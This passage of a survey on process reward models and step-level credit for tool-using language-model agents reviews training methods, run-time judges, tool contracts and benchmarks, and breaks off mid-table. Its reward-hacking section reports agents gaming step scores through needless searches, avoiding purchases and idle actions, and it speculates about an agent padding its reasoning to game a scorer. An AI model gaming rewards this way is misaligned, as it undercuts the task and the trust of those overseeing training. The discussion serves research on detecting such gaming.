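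Ma and colleagues tested the method on agents that answer questions with a search engine and agents that solve mathematical problems by writing Python code. The table shows average percentage accuracy across seven sets of questions for search and five for mathematics.

| Agent | PPO | PPO with call scores | GRPO | GRPO with call scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 3 billion parameters | 32.75 | 34.93 | 42.33 | 43.49 |
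| Search, 7 billion | 37.94 | 39.95 | 46.90 | 48.62 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 41.47 | 43.49 | 43.18 | 45.42 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 51.76 | 53.35 | 52.19 | 53.70 |

The call scores raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.2 points. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, although the results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. The gains are modest. For the larger search agent, switching from PPO to GRPO added 9 points, about five times as much as adding call scores to either method.

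The turn-by-turn comparison mattered because later calls tend to score lower. An early mistake makes the calls that follow less useful. Suppose first calls average 0.8, third calls average 0.4, and the group mean is 0.6. If the method compared every call with the group mean, a typical third call would get a negative relative score, and the agent would learn to avoid the penalty by stopping after two calls. If it instead compares third calls only with each other, a typical one gets a relative score of zero, so the agent has nothing to gain by stopping early.

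Ma and colleagues observed this effect. Agents trained with whole-group normalisation made 2.36 calls per question, compared with 2.72 for turn-by-turn normalisation. (The paper labels these counts as PPO results, probably by mistake, since PPO doesn't compare attempts within a group.) Accuracy was 41.18% with whole-group normalisation and 42.47% with turn-by-turn normalisation. But turn-by-turn normalisation also has a drawback. If only one attempt reaches a fifth call, there is no other fifth call to compare it with, so that call scores zero regardless of its quality.

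### Asking a general model about each step

DM-PRM, which Fan and colleagues published on 1 December 2026, needs no labelled trajectories, whereas the Tool-call Reward Model needs thousands. It uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After each attempt, Jev receives the task and a log of the agent's actions and observations, then gives the probability that each step made progress towards completing the task.

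If p is the probability of "yes", the step's credit is

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p over all the steps of all eight attempts at the task. The floor of 0.1 stops the formula from magnifying tiny differences when all the steps score nearly alike. The step's total advantage is the one from the outcome plus w × c, where w is a weight.

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds. Each failed attempt then has an outcome advantage of −0.38. If μ is 0.15 and σ is 0.2, a useful step with p = 0.45 in a failed attempt has a credit of +1.5. With w = 1, its total is +1.12, so training makes the step more likely despite the failure. A useless step with p = 0.05 in the same attempt has a credit of −0.5 and a total of −0.88. If all eight attempts fail, the outcome contributes nothing, but the two steps still have totals of +1.5 and −0.5 from their credits.

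Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each environment. On ALFWorld, where they used w = 1, DM-PRM raised GRPO's average success rate over three training runs from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms the agent had trained in, and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms. On WebShop, success rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. The scoring for an ALFWorld run cost less than $20 and took under 2% of the training time. The agents also learned to finish sooner, so the whole run was shorter than with GRPO alone.

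The standard WebShop software shuffles the shopping tasks in a way that puts 91% of the test tasks for a given environment in the training set too. On a split without this overlap, success rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, a gain of about 8 points instead of 13. This comparison used one training run per method.

WebShop also required a different formula. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases had an average p of 0.08 in the first round. Searches averaged 0.46, and the mean over all steps was 0.20. With a single mean for all steps, nearly every purchase got a negative credit and nearly every search a positive one. In a trial run, the agent learned to browse instead of buying, although it can't complete any task without buying something. Within three rounds, the number of attempts that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128.

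The solution was to compare each step with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases. A purchase with p = 0.15 is below the overall mean of 0.20 but above the purchase mean of 0.08, so its credit becomes positive. Within each group of attempts, the credits for each kind add up to zero. The agent can learn from them which product to buy, but it learns whether to buy from the outcome. Ma and colleagues' turn-by-turn normalisation addresses the same problem, that a call can score low because of its type.

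Someone has to define the kinds, which is easy in an online shop with a few types of page and button. But an agent with thousands of tools might use most of them only once in eight attempts, so those calls would have nothing to be compared with and would get no credit.

The input to DM-PRM's judge also includes the outcome of the attempt, in the last line of the log. This is legitimate in training, where the outcome is available anyway, but it means that the step scores aren't independent evidence. The outcome seems to matter little on ALFWorld, where it explained 7% of the variation in the scores and the kind of step explained 39%. On WebShop, the judge is instructed to use the outcome. If the purchase was right, it should conclude that the agent opened the right product and selected the right options. The judge is therefore partly spreading a known result over the steps. Fan and colleagues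 report no training run in which the outcome is hidden from the judge, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on it.

The method also requires manual work. The ALFWorld question defines what counts as progress, such as opening a cupboard that the agent hasn't searched and that could hold a needed object. For WebShop, Fan and colleagues chose among four wordings by testing them on scripted examples.

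The credit can also change what the agent eventually learns to do. Some added rewards avoid this, such as the change in the chance of success discussed earlier, because a detour can't increase their total. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that DM-PRM's credits offer no such guarantee. An agent trained with them maximises a mixture of success and step scores, and the best policy for the mixture may not be the best for the task. Fan and colleagues argue that the two policies stay close because the judge is asked about progress and useless steps score low. Their argument depends on the judge being right about which steps are useful.

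### Step credit without a step judge

Other methods calculate the credit for each step from the outcomes. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) finds situations that several attempts at a task have in common and compares what the agent did next. Suppose three attempts reach the same kitchen with the same observation. In one, the agent opens the fridge and goes on to succeed. In the other two, it walks away and fails. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the three actions have values of 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.41 for opening the fridge and −0.71 for walking away. GiGPO adds each action's score to the advantage for the whole trajectory.

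Fan and colleagues trained GiGPO on the same tasks, with and without DM-PRM. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |

Without a judge, GiGPO gained 20 points over GRPO in familiar rooms, while DM-PRM gained 23.7. That 3.7-point difference could be chance. In new rooms, DM-PRM's lead over GiGPO was larger and more reliable. DM-PRM also learned faster, reaching 80% success after 70 rounds of training, while GiGPO took 120. GiGPO learns nothing when all the attempts fail, because every action then leads to the same result.

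In familiar rooms, agents trained using GRPO with DM-PRM solved more tasks within the 50-step limit than those trained using GiGPO, but fewer within ten steps (53.4% against 62.9%). The step credit may have kept rewarding agents for exploring after they no longer needed to. But GiGPO's discount for delay also favours quick solutions, which could explain the difference instead.

GiGPO depends on situations that recur exactly. Situations recur in a game with a few rooms, but two agents searching the web will rarely read the same page at the same point. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with several methods and found that GiGPO did worse than plain GRPO. Averaged over four benchmarks, GiGPO scored 26.5 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 29.7 with a 30-billion-parameter one, while GRPO scored 29.5 and 32.5.

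Their own method, also called TRACE, uses the correct answer, which is known during training. A frozen copy of the original model reads the trajectory up to a given point. The method then measures how probable the correct answer is as a continuation. The less probable it is, the larger the gap:

gap = 0.1 − average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

The credit for a call is the logarithm of the ratio of the gap before the call to the gap after it. A call that halves the gap gets ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that leaves the gap unchanged gets zero. Because credit depends on the ratio, a reduction from 0.2 to 0.1 counts for much more than one from 5.1 to 5.0. The smaller model scored 35.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, when trained with this credit. It scored 32.4 when the credit was the raw change in log-probability, and 30.0 with GRPO and no step credit.

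The credits along a trajectory add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so extra calls that find nothing don't increase the total. But credit for a single call tends to come too late. For example, a search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes predictable only when the agent opens one of them. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next two calls, with weights in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.64.

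The table applies both versions to the Madrid trajectory, using invented gaps that start at 2.0. The last row leaves out a term that TRACE adds for the outcome.

| | 1: find date | 2: search again | 3: wrong month | 4: repair | 5: Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after the call | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Credit for the call alone | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.32 | +2.08 |
| Average with the next two calls | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.61 | +1.10 | +2.08 |

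Knowing the date doesn't make "13 degrees" easier to predict, so the call that found the date gets no credit on its own. Averaging doesn't help either, because the temperatures come too late to fall within the window. The call for the wrong month gets +0.61 because two useful calls follow it. Even the redundant search gets a little credit, so the guarantee against extra calls no longer holds exactly. A longer window would give the date call credit, but it would also reward more of the calls that happened to come before a useful one. In Tao and colleagues' tests, looking a few calls ahead raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 30.0% to 35.6%, but the longest window they tried lowered it to 28.9%.

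TRACE averaged 34.0 across the four benchmarks with the smaller model, compared with 29.5 for GRPO, and 38.1 with the larger model, compared with 32.5. The agents trained on a fixed collection of documents, but three of the four benchmarks used the live web. Most of the results come from single training runs, though TRACE beat GRPO on every benchmark at both sizes. Unlike GiGPO, TRACE can also learn from a group in which every attempt fails, because it needs only the correct answer, not a successful attempt.

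The method works only for tasks with one short, known answer. A coding agent can fix a bug in many ways, so the probability of one particular patch is a poor measure of the agent's progress. The same is true of travel plans and reports, where outcome supervision is also weakest.

### Reward hacking

An agent that stops searching early or avoids buying is raising its step scores at the expense of the task. Step scores can also lead an agent to search too much. Ma and colleagues trained a search agent with PPO and scored only the quality of its calls, so any well-worded search earned a reward, whether or not the agent needed the information. The agent made 3.96 calls per question, compared with 2.75 when the scores also counted whether each call was necessary. With quality scores alone, its accuracy was 31.07%, lower than the 32.75% for the same agent trained without step scores.

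Fan and colleagues deliberately created another case by replacing DM-PRM's judge with a simple rule. A step scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step, and 1 otherwise. The agent learned to look around, check what it was carrying and examine objects. These actions always have some effect in the game, so they satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds of training, the agent solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are very large.

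An agent might be able to game TRACE in a different way, because the frozen model's input includes the agent's thoughts as well as the tools' replies. The agent could list many candidate answers in its thoughts, which might make the correct one more predictable without any new evidence. Tao and colleagues don't report such behaviour. More generally, rewarding an agent for what it writes in its thoughts can make them a less faithful record of what it does.

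The simplest protection is to give the step scores a low weight, so that the final result dominates. Ma and colleagues tried four weights with PPO and the smaller search agent. Accuracy was 32.17% with a weight of 0.01, 34.93% with 0.05, 34.14% with 0.1 and 30.56% with 0.3. The lowest and highest weights both did worse than using no step scores. On WebShop, Fan and colleagues reduced the weight from 1 to 0.3 because the agent had learned to put off buying. The right weight varies with the task and the training method, and finding it takes several training runs. A low weight also loses much of the benefit of step scores, because a good call in a failed attempt is still punished.

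Another approach is to stop good marks from making up for serious faults. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has a judge assess whether each step made progress, used the available information properly and kept to the task's requirements. A step that makes progress can earn up to +0.5, but a step that breaks a core requirement scores −0.9 whatever else it achieved. A call that returns an error can score at most −0.1, and an exact repeat of a failed call at most −0.5.

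Zhong and colleagues tested ProCAP on simulated everyday apps and on office, technical and analysis tasks. Its average score was 50.4 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 65.1 with a 9-billion-parameter one, compared with 46.3 and 55.2 for GRPO. Adding step credit did not always improve on GRPO, however. A method that gives each step a single verdict scored 44.5 and 59.7, worse than GRPO with the smaller model but better with the larger one. A method that compares attempts that reach the same situation, as GiGPO does, was worse than GRPO at both sizes.

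ProCAP's limits can also be unfair to the agent. In one case, a program's crash revealed the bug the agent needed to fix, but the step still got −0.1. A tool outage would lower the score in the same way, even though the agent wasn't at fault. The judge is also far from perfect. Its labels matched AI-generated reference labels on 74.2% of 400 sampled steps. Zhong and colleagues also compared step credits with human judgements, but only in a case study of one task.

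Comparing attempts provides a check without a judge. In Yin, Yin and colleagues' *Self-Credit* (2026), whenever the agent's history grows too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the steps that contained important evidence. If the attempt succeeds, those steps get extra credit. An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the method looks for similar steps in the other attempts. It increases the extra credit if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite such a step, and removes it if both successful and failed attempts do. A step that only failed attempts cite can receive a heavier penalty.

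On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit beat the best competing method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. Self-Credit compares similar steps, so it works only if such steps recur. For search, Yin and colleagues treat two queries as similar if they return largely the same documents, which is less strict than GiGPO's requirement of an identical observation. They also assume that each step contributes to the outcome independently of the others. This assumption fails in the Madrid trajectory, where the weather calls are useful only if the agent has the right date. Since the method adjusts advantages computed from the outcome, it has nothing to adjust when every attempt fails.

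Researchers can also look for signs of hacking during training, such as failed attempts with unusually high step scores. Fan and colleagues checked the first 25 rounds of an ALFWorld run and found that hardly any failed attempt had a higher average step score than the median successful one. That is reassuring, but the judge was given each attempt's outcome and may have scored the steps of failed attempts lower for that reason. The check also covers only the first sixth of training, before the agent has had much time to find the judge's weaknesses. A stronger test would be to have people label a sample of steps from the end of training without knowing the outcomes.

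## How are step scores used while an agent is working?

Step scores can also help an agent after training. At step 3 of the Madrid trajectory, a step judge could pick a better call than the one for 12 June before any call runs, or warn the agent afterwards that the month looks wrong. A program can catch some mistakes without a judge by blocking any call that breaks a written rule, such as a weather request without a city.

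### Searching among possible actions

Search is easy when an agent can try an action, look at the result and go back, as in the simulated shop where Xi and colleagues' agent developed eight partial trajectories at once. It is harder with live tools, because the agent often can't undo an action.

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) shows that the problem affects even coding agents, which often work inside a container, an isolated environment on one computer. Saving and restoring a container can break programs that run in the background. Repeating all the agent's commands in a fresh container is slow and may produce a different state, because some results depend on the clock or the order in which processes run.

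An agent can search one step ahead by drafting several actions and running only the one that a judge scores highest, as Kim and colleagues' web agent did. Zainullina and colleagues tested this on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. With four drafts per step, a 72-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 22.8% to 32.4%. Choosing the best of ten finished attempts instead raised it to 37.6%, and combining the two methods raised it to 44.1%. The same judge also raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o from 22.0% to 29.2%, although the judge's training data contained none of GPT-4o's trajectories.

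The gains stopped beyond eight drafts, apparently because the judge could no longer identify the best one. The search also raised the average scores of trajectories that went on to fail. Picking the highest of many scores favours actions that the judge overrates, so an agent can exploit a judge's errors without further training.

Other coding agents use a similar search. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) uses a trained PRM to pick the next action, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores each draft against criteria written for the particular bug, because running the full test suite on every draft would take too much compute. In both cases, the judge doesn't have the observation, but it could still reject the call for 12 June by comparing the date with the result of step 1.

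### Searching inside a single call

While the agent is still writing a call, there is nothing to undo, even if the finished call would delete a file. *ToolPRM* takes advantage of this by scoring the tool's name and then each parameter value as the model writes them. A program labels the training data by exact comparison with accepted answers. It marks each of these choices right or wrong, and does the same for the complete set of parameters, the complete call and the whole response, which may contain several calls. In part of the data, random strings replace the names of tools and parameters, so the PRM has to rely on the descriptions.

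The PRM is a language model with 3 billion parameters that predicts "+" or "−" after each decision. If s₊ and s₋ are its raw scores for the two symbols, the decision's score is

s = e^(s₊) / (e^(s₊) + e^(s₋)).

For example, raw scores of 2 and −1 give 0.95. The search keeps N partial calls at a time and extends each in M ways. The PRM scores the N × M results, and the search keeps the best N for the next decision.

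*ToolPRM* recommends a large M and a small N, or "explore more but retain less". An invented example shows why. The agent is writing the call for Madrid's temperature and has four drafts of the tool's name. Two name the right tool (which gives past weather), one names a forecast tool and one names web search. The agent has a 30% chance of writing 12 July each time it writes a date. The table compares two ways of using four attempts per decision, assuming that the PRM always recognises the right choice.

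| Decision | Keep 1 draft, extend it 4 ways | Keep 4 drafts, extend each 1 way |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | One draft with the right tool survives | All four survive, two with the wrong tool |
| City | All four extensions say Madrid, and one survives | All four say Madrid and survive |
| Date | Four attempts with the right tool | Two attempts with the right tool, two wasted |
| Chance of a correct call | 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% | 1 − 0.7² = 51% |

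A draft with the wrong tool can't become a correct call, so every attempt to complete it is wasted. But keeping only one draft is risky if the PRM makes mistakes. If it scored the draft with the forecast tool highest, the search would have no draft left with the right tool. The advice also applies less well to whole steps, because an agent can often repair a bad call with another one, as it does at step 4.

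On unseen test calls, *ToolPRM* classified whole responses as right or wrong with 99.38% accuracy. An ORM trained on the same calls reached 98.39%, and a coarser PRM, trained without the labels for individual parameter values, reached 99.06%. Calling every response correct would have scored about 79%. The finer labels cut the ORM's error rate by more than half, from 1.61% to 0.62%. This is a cleaner comparison than the one on ToolComp because all three models were trained on the same responses and predicted the same thing.

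The gains in actual tool calling were smaller. The next table shows average accuracy (%) on four parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Model writing the calls | Alone | Best-of-n with the ORM | Search with ToolPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 82.79 | 83.94 | 85.61 |
| 3 billion | 86.86 | 86.02 | 88.88 |
| 7 billion | 88.65 | 87.40 | 89.52 |

The ORM made two of the three models worse despite its 98% accuracy. *ToolPRM* suggests that random sampling introduces small errors into the drafts, and one error is enough to ruin a call. On ToolAlpaca, another benchmark, the search added 3.6 points for the smallest model but about half a point for the others. Neither benchmark test includes a search guided by the coarser PRM, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from labelling individual values.

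### Advising a running agent

SWE-PRM, a 2025 system for coding agents, has a judge review the work at regular intervals and send written advice instead of a numerical score. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the method. At each review, the judge reads the task and the eight most recent steps, and checks them against a list of twelve common inefficiencies. Unless the judge considers the agent on track, it adds its advice to the agent's context, but the agent can ignore the advice.

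In the reproduction, the judge also reviewed the work after events such as repeated actions or errors. Mei and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and the open model Qwen3.8-27B as the agent. They compared SWE-PRM with their own system, Opera, on three sets of programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| System | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | DeepSWE |
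|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 65.9 | 75.3 | 32.4 |
| SWE-PRM | 68.9 | 77.7 | 36.6 |
| Opera without audits | 68.5 | 78.3 | 36.9 |
| Opera | 73.8 | 79.3 | 41.3 |

SWE-PRM added 2.4 to 4.2 points. These gains are about the size of the variation between runs, though scores rose on all three benchmarks.

Opera gives the agent one correction at a time and follows up until the problem is solved. Before the agent sees a correction, a separate call to the judge model checks whether the evidence supports the diagnosis and whether the correction is necessary. Another audit checks whether the problem has been solved. Without these audits, Opera did about as well as SWE-PRM, so its advantage seems to come mainly from withholding bad advice and not dropping good advice too soon.

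A judge's advice can't make up for an agent's lack of ability. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller agent, solved no DeepSWE tasks with or without Opera. But the judge doesn't have to be a stronger model than the agent. When Qwen3.8-27B reviewed its own work, its solve rate on DeepSWE rose by 6.2 percentage points, although the comparison doesn't account for the extra computation the reviews took.

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, measured the cost of a similar arrangement, using error categories inspired by SWE-PRM. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent Qwen3-32B solved 8.8% of problems alone, at $0.05 per attempt. With Claude Opus 4.6 advising it every five or ten steps, it solved 26.8% at $0.28. With a trained judge of 8 billion parameters instead, it solved only 13.8%, but at $0.03 or $0.04. The cost per solved problem was therefore about $0.57 alone, $1.04 with Opus and at most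 $0.29 with the small judge. A judge can reduce the total cost if it helps the agent finish in fewer steps. With the small judge, another agent, Qwen3-Next-80B, solved 25.2% of problems instead of 20.0%, and its cost per attempt fell from $0.08 to $0.03.

These judges gave only general guidance. When Gandhi and colleagues let Opus suggest specific commands and code, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of problems. But on 23 of the 50 problems they examined, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final patch from the judge. Gains from detailed advice therefore partly reflect the judge's own ability to do the task.

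### Contracts on tool calls

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, replace the judge's opinion with a contract for each tool. The idea comes from Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for proving that programs are correct. A contract has the form

{P} t {Q},

where P is a condition that must hold before tool t runs and Q is a condition that must hold afterwards. The system keeps a record of trusted facts, such as the user's location. A program checks P against the record and rules out the tool if P fails. After the call, it checks the reply against Q and adds the reply to the record only if it passes. If it fails, the program discards the reply and tries another tool.

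For the weather tool in the Madrid task, P might require a city and a date in the record, and Q might require the reply to contain a numerical temperature. Once someone has written these conditions, checking them does not require a model's judgement.

Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on navigation, code-repository and financial tasks with real MCP servers. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

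| Checks | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the call | 57.0 | 38.0 |
| After only | 52.5 | 34.5 |
| Before only | 46.2 | 30.9 |
| None | 37.6 | 27.2 |

Checking replies helped more than checking calls before they ran. But only checking calls beforehand can prevent harm, because discarding the reply to a payment call doesn't return the money. The rule of trying another tool could even cause a second payment if the first went through but its receipt lacked a field.

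The program rejected 17.6% of calls in advance, mostly because they contained invented values or had the wrong format. It rejected the replies to another 11.8%, and more than half of those replies were empty. These counts don't show how many rejections were mistakes. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks about the weather in New York and a tool replies that it is sunny and 72 degrees. The program discards this good answer because the contract also requires the humidity.

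Contracts also miss any mistake that their conditions don't cover, as *VReAct* (2026) points out about program checks. The call for 12 June has a valid city and date, and the reply has a temperature, so both conditions hold even though the date is wrong. Requiring the date to match the one from step 1 would catch the mistake, but it would also block a sensible comparison with the day before. A learned judge can use the user's question to tell these cases apart, though it will sometimes get them wrong.

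Many rules need both a check by a program and a judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. A program that only looked for a mention of a conflict would approve disclosures that nobody had assessed.

A system can also combine blocking a call with advice. *PolicyGuide* (2026) intercepts a call if it would change something and the current stage of the customer's request doesn't authorise it. A language model then tells the agent what to do instead, so the agent can continue the task.

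### The cost of judging every step

Judging each step once raises the model calls in a 20-step run from 20 to 40. If each judgement takes two seconds and the agent has to wait for it, the run takes 40 seconds longer. With four drafts per step, the agent writes 80 drafts and the judge scores them all. Much of this work can happen in parallel, but at each step the agent still has to wait for the longest draft and then for its score.

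A judge can use more tokens reading the history than writing its verdicts. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the judge reads the whole trajectory each time. Over 20 steps, it reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens. Reviewing every five steps reduces this to 50,000, and limiting each review to the last eight steps, as SWE-PRM does, reduces it further to 29,000. However, a review after step 5 comes too late to stop a harmful call at step 3.

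Program checks take far less time. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), checking 43 contracts before a call in a customer-service benchmark took less than 1.4 milliseconds in 99% of cases. At that speed, 20 such checks would add less than 28 milliseconds. Complete systems are hard to compare, though. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that five of six run-time monitoring systems gave no figure for their overhead, and that none of the studies it covered measured the effect on the total time to finish a task.

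### False alarms

A judge that rarely flags correct steps can still interrupt most flawless runs. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 64% of flawless 20-step runs (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 87% of flawless 40-step runs. To interrupt only 5% of flawless 20-step runs, it could flag no more than about one correct step in 390. Real errors probably cluster, since a judge that misunderstands a task may flag several of its steps. It would then interrupt fewer runs, but some of them repeatedly.

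Harmful steps are also rare in many settings, so most alarms may be false. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 steps are harmful, and the judge catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of the rest. The judge then raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A person who has to confirm every flagged step would soon have good reason to stop reading carefully.

One remedy is to check only the calls that change something. If a 20-step run contains two such calls, a 5% false-alarm rate interrupts about 10% of flawless runs instead of 64%. This requires identifying those calls, but many real tools don't specify whether a call changes anything. *Learn then Bet* (2026) instead trains a monitor with an error budget, which controls the trade-off between unnecessary interventions and missed failures.

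Program checks can raise false alarms too. Althoubi (2026, *Look Before You Leap*) built a program that inspects shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer, before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10% of valid ones. All the false alarms came from checking command options against incomplete help texts. The checks for syntax and for whether the named program exists caught half of the errors without raising any false alarms. It would make sense to let such exact checks block a command and to treat the less reliable ones as warnings.

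How much a false alarm matters depends on what the agent does next. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge to predict failure. Given a failing case and a successful one, it would score the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure during a run, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% even with the least harmful version. Two other agents lost little or nothing, and none of the three improved.

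Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a simple formula. If the agent fails on a fraction p of tasks without help, the intervention rescues a fraction r of those failures, and it spoils a fraction d of the successes, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

The intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d/(r + d), where r is the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues and d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that it causes to fail. In a 50-task trial on the household game ALFWorld, p was 89%, r was about 12% and d was about 56%, which implies a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d, an agent that failed only half the time would lose 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a trial before turning on a judge, but the agent in this one succeeded so rarely that the estimate of d rested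 on only about five tasks in each run.

Better predictions would have helped only a little. On HotpotQA, another agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% when the judge interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to succeed. A judge that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success to only 64.7%, while always choosing the better of two finished attempts would have raised it to 68%.

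These interventions were crude, and more specific advice such as Opera's may do less harm. But when Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written for the situation, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%. Mei and colleagues found that stronger agents benefited more often from advice on tasks they couldn't otherwise solve, but with advice they also failed more often on tasks they would have solved without it. They suggest that stronger agents follow advice more readily, whether or not it is right.

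## What do benchmarks with few tools leave out?

Most of the experiments described so far gave the agent a short, fixed list of tools. ToolComp has 11, and its Chat subset has two. Nath and colleagues looked for tools that covered a broad range of uses, overlapped enough to allow several routes to an answer, and needed no specialist knowledge. They kept the tasks to text so that a low score would reflect weak multi-step reasoning rather than, say, trouble reading an image.

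A small set of tools makes careful labelling practical. An annotator can learn how 11 tools behave, make the same calls as the agent and compare the results. Researchers can also keep the conditions stable. When a tool failed because of a rate limit (a cap on the number of requests a service accepts), Nath and colleagues ran the task again so that the scores wouldn't depend on how busy the service was.

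An acknowledged limitation of benchmarks with few tools is that the tools mainly retrieve information and process data, while other systems also call specialist models. In everyday use, an agent also has to find the right tool among many. Some tools won't work, some will change, and some calls will have lasting effects. These conditions make tasks harder and make it less clear what counts as a correct step.

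### Finding the right tool

In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) found 124,267 separate MCP servers listed on 17 online marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tool definitions from their source code. They read the code without running it, so the total probably includes many tools that no longer work. Even at 100 tokens per definition, the full list would come to about 133 million tokens. That is far too many to show an agent for each task, so some program has to draw up a shortlist first.

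Many of these tools do the same job. Tang and colleagues sorted them into 58,915 capabilities and found that 98.5% of tools had at least one alternative. For instance, 18 tools from different servers send an email through Gmail, with names such as "gmail_send" and "send_via_gmail". The 98.5% is approximate, because in a check only 85% of the pairs of tools filed under the same capability were comparable. Nearly a quarter of the capabilities have only one tool.

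*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can choose the tools they need from a shortlist. Experts wrote 1,000 tasks for 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. For each task, the agent sees between 6 and 37 tools and needs only 2 to 8 of them. The others are distractors, plausible tools that the task doesn't require. The request never names a tool, and 98.6% of the tasks need tools from at least two servers.

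A model checks the agent's final answer against a list of facts and scores each fact 1, 0.5 or 0. The agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. In one example on Scale AI's leaderboard page, a user wants the abstract of a paper on advertising and some details of the company's most engaging campaign. GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in a store of facts about construction companies. It then gave up, although the data was in a Notion database. It got two of the five facts right, so it scored 0.4 and failed.

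The best score in the paper was 82.2%. On the current leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has 88.1%, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 has 85.8%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

An automated system also assigned one main cause to each failure. The table gives the percentage of failures with each cause for all 20 models in the paper and for three of them.

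| Main cause | All models | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | o3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 9.0 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Badly formed call | 6.9 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| No tool call at all | 10.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 40.1 |
| Failure to recover from an error | 10.3 | 12.0 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Stopping too early | 18.7 | 3.8 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| Misunderstanding the task | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Combining the results wrongly | 12.0 | 25.0 | 11.2 | 4.5 |
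| Other | 17.5 | 22.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 |

Claude Opus 4.7 failed about 209 of the 1,000 tasks, and the wrong tool was the main cause in only three or four of those failures. The strongest models can evidently choose well from about 15 tools. This doesn't show that they can choose well from a million, where the shortlist may leave out the right tool. The layout of the list also matters. When Tang and colleagues grouped the candidate tools by function instead of listing them one after another, all four models they tested completed more MCP-Atlas tasks, with gains of up to 12 points when the list was crowded.

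The GLM 4.5 example shows how a large choice of tools complicates step labels. Someone who knows where the campaign data is might mark the search of the wrong store as incorrect. But the agent could only find that out by searching, so a neutral label seems fairer. The mistake was to stop after that search, and only the final answer can get a −1 for it.

In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the right tools are missing. They turned worked solutions from the MATH dataset into 12,369 small Python tools and kept 7,699 problems. The model can read a tool's description but not its code. It gets the intended tools alone, the intended tools with distractors, or distractors alone. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved, then the percentage in which it called a tool.

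| Model | Intended tools | Intended tools and 5 distractors | 5 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
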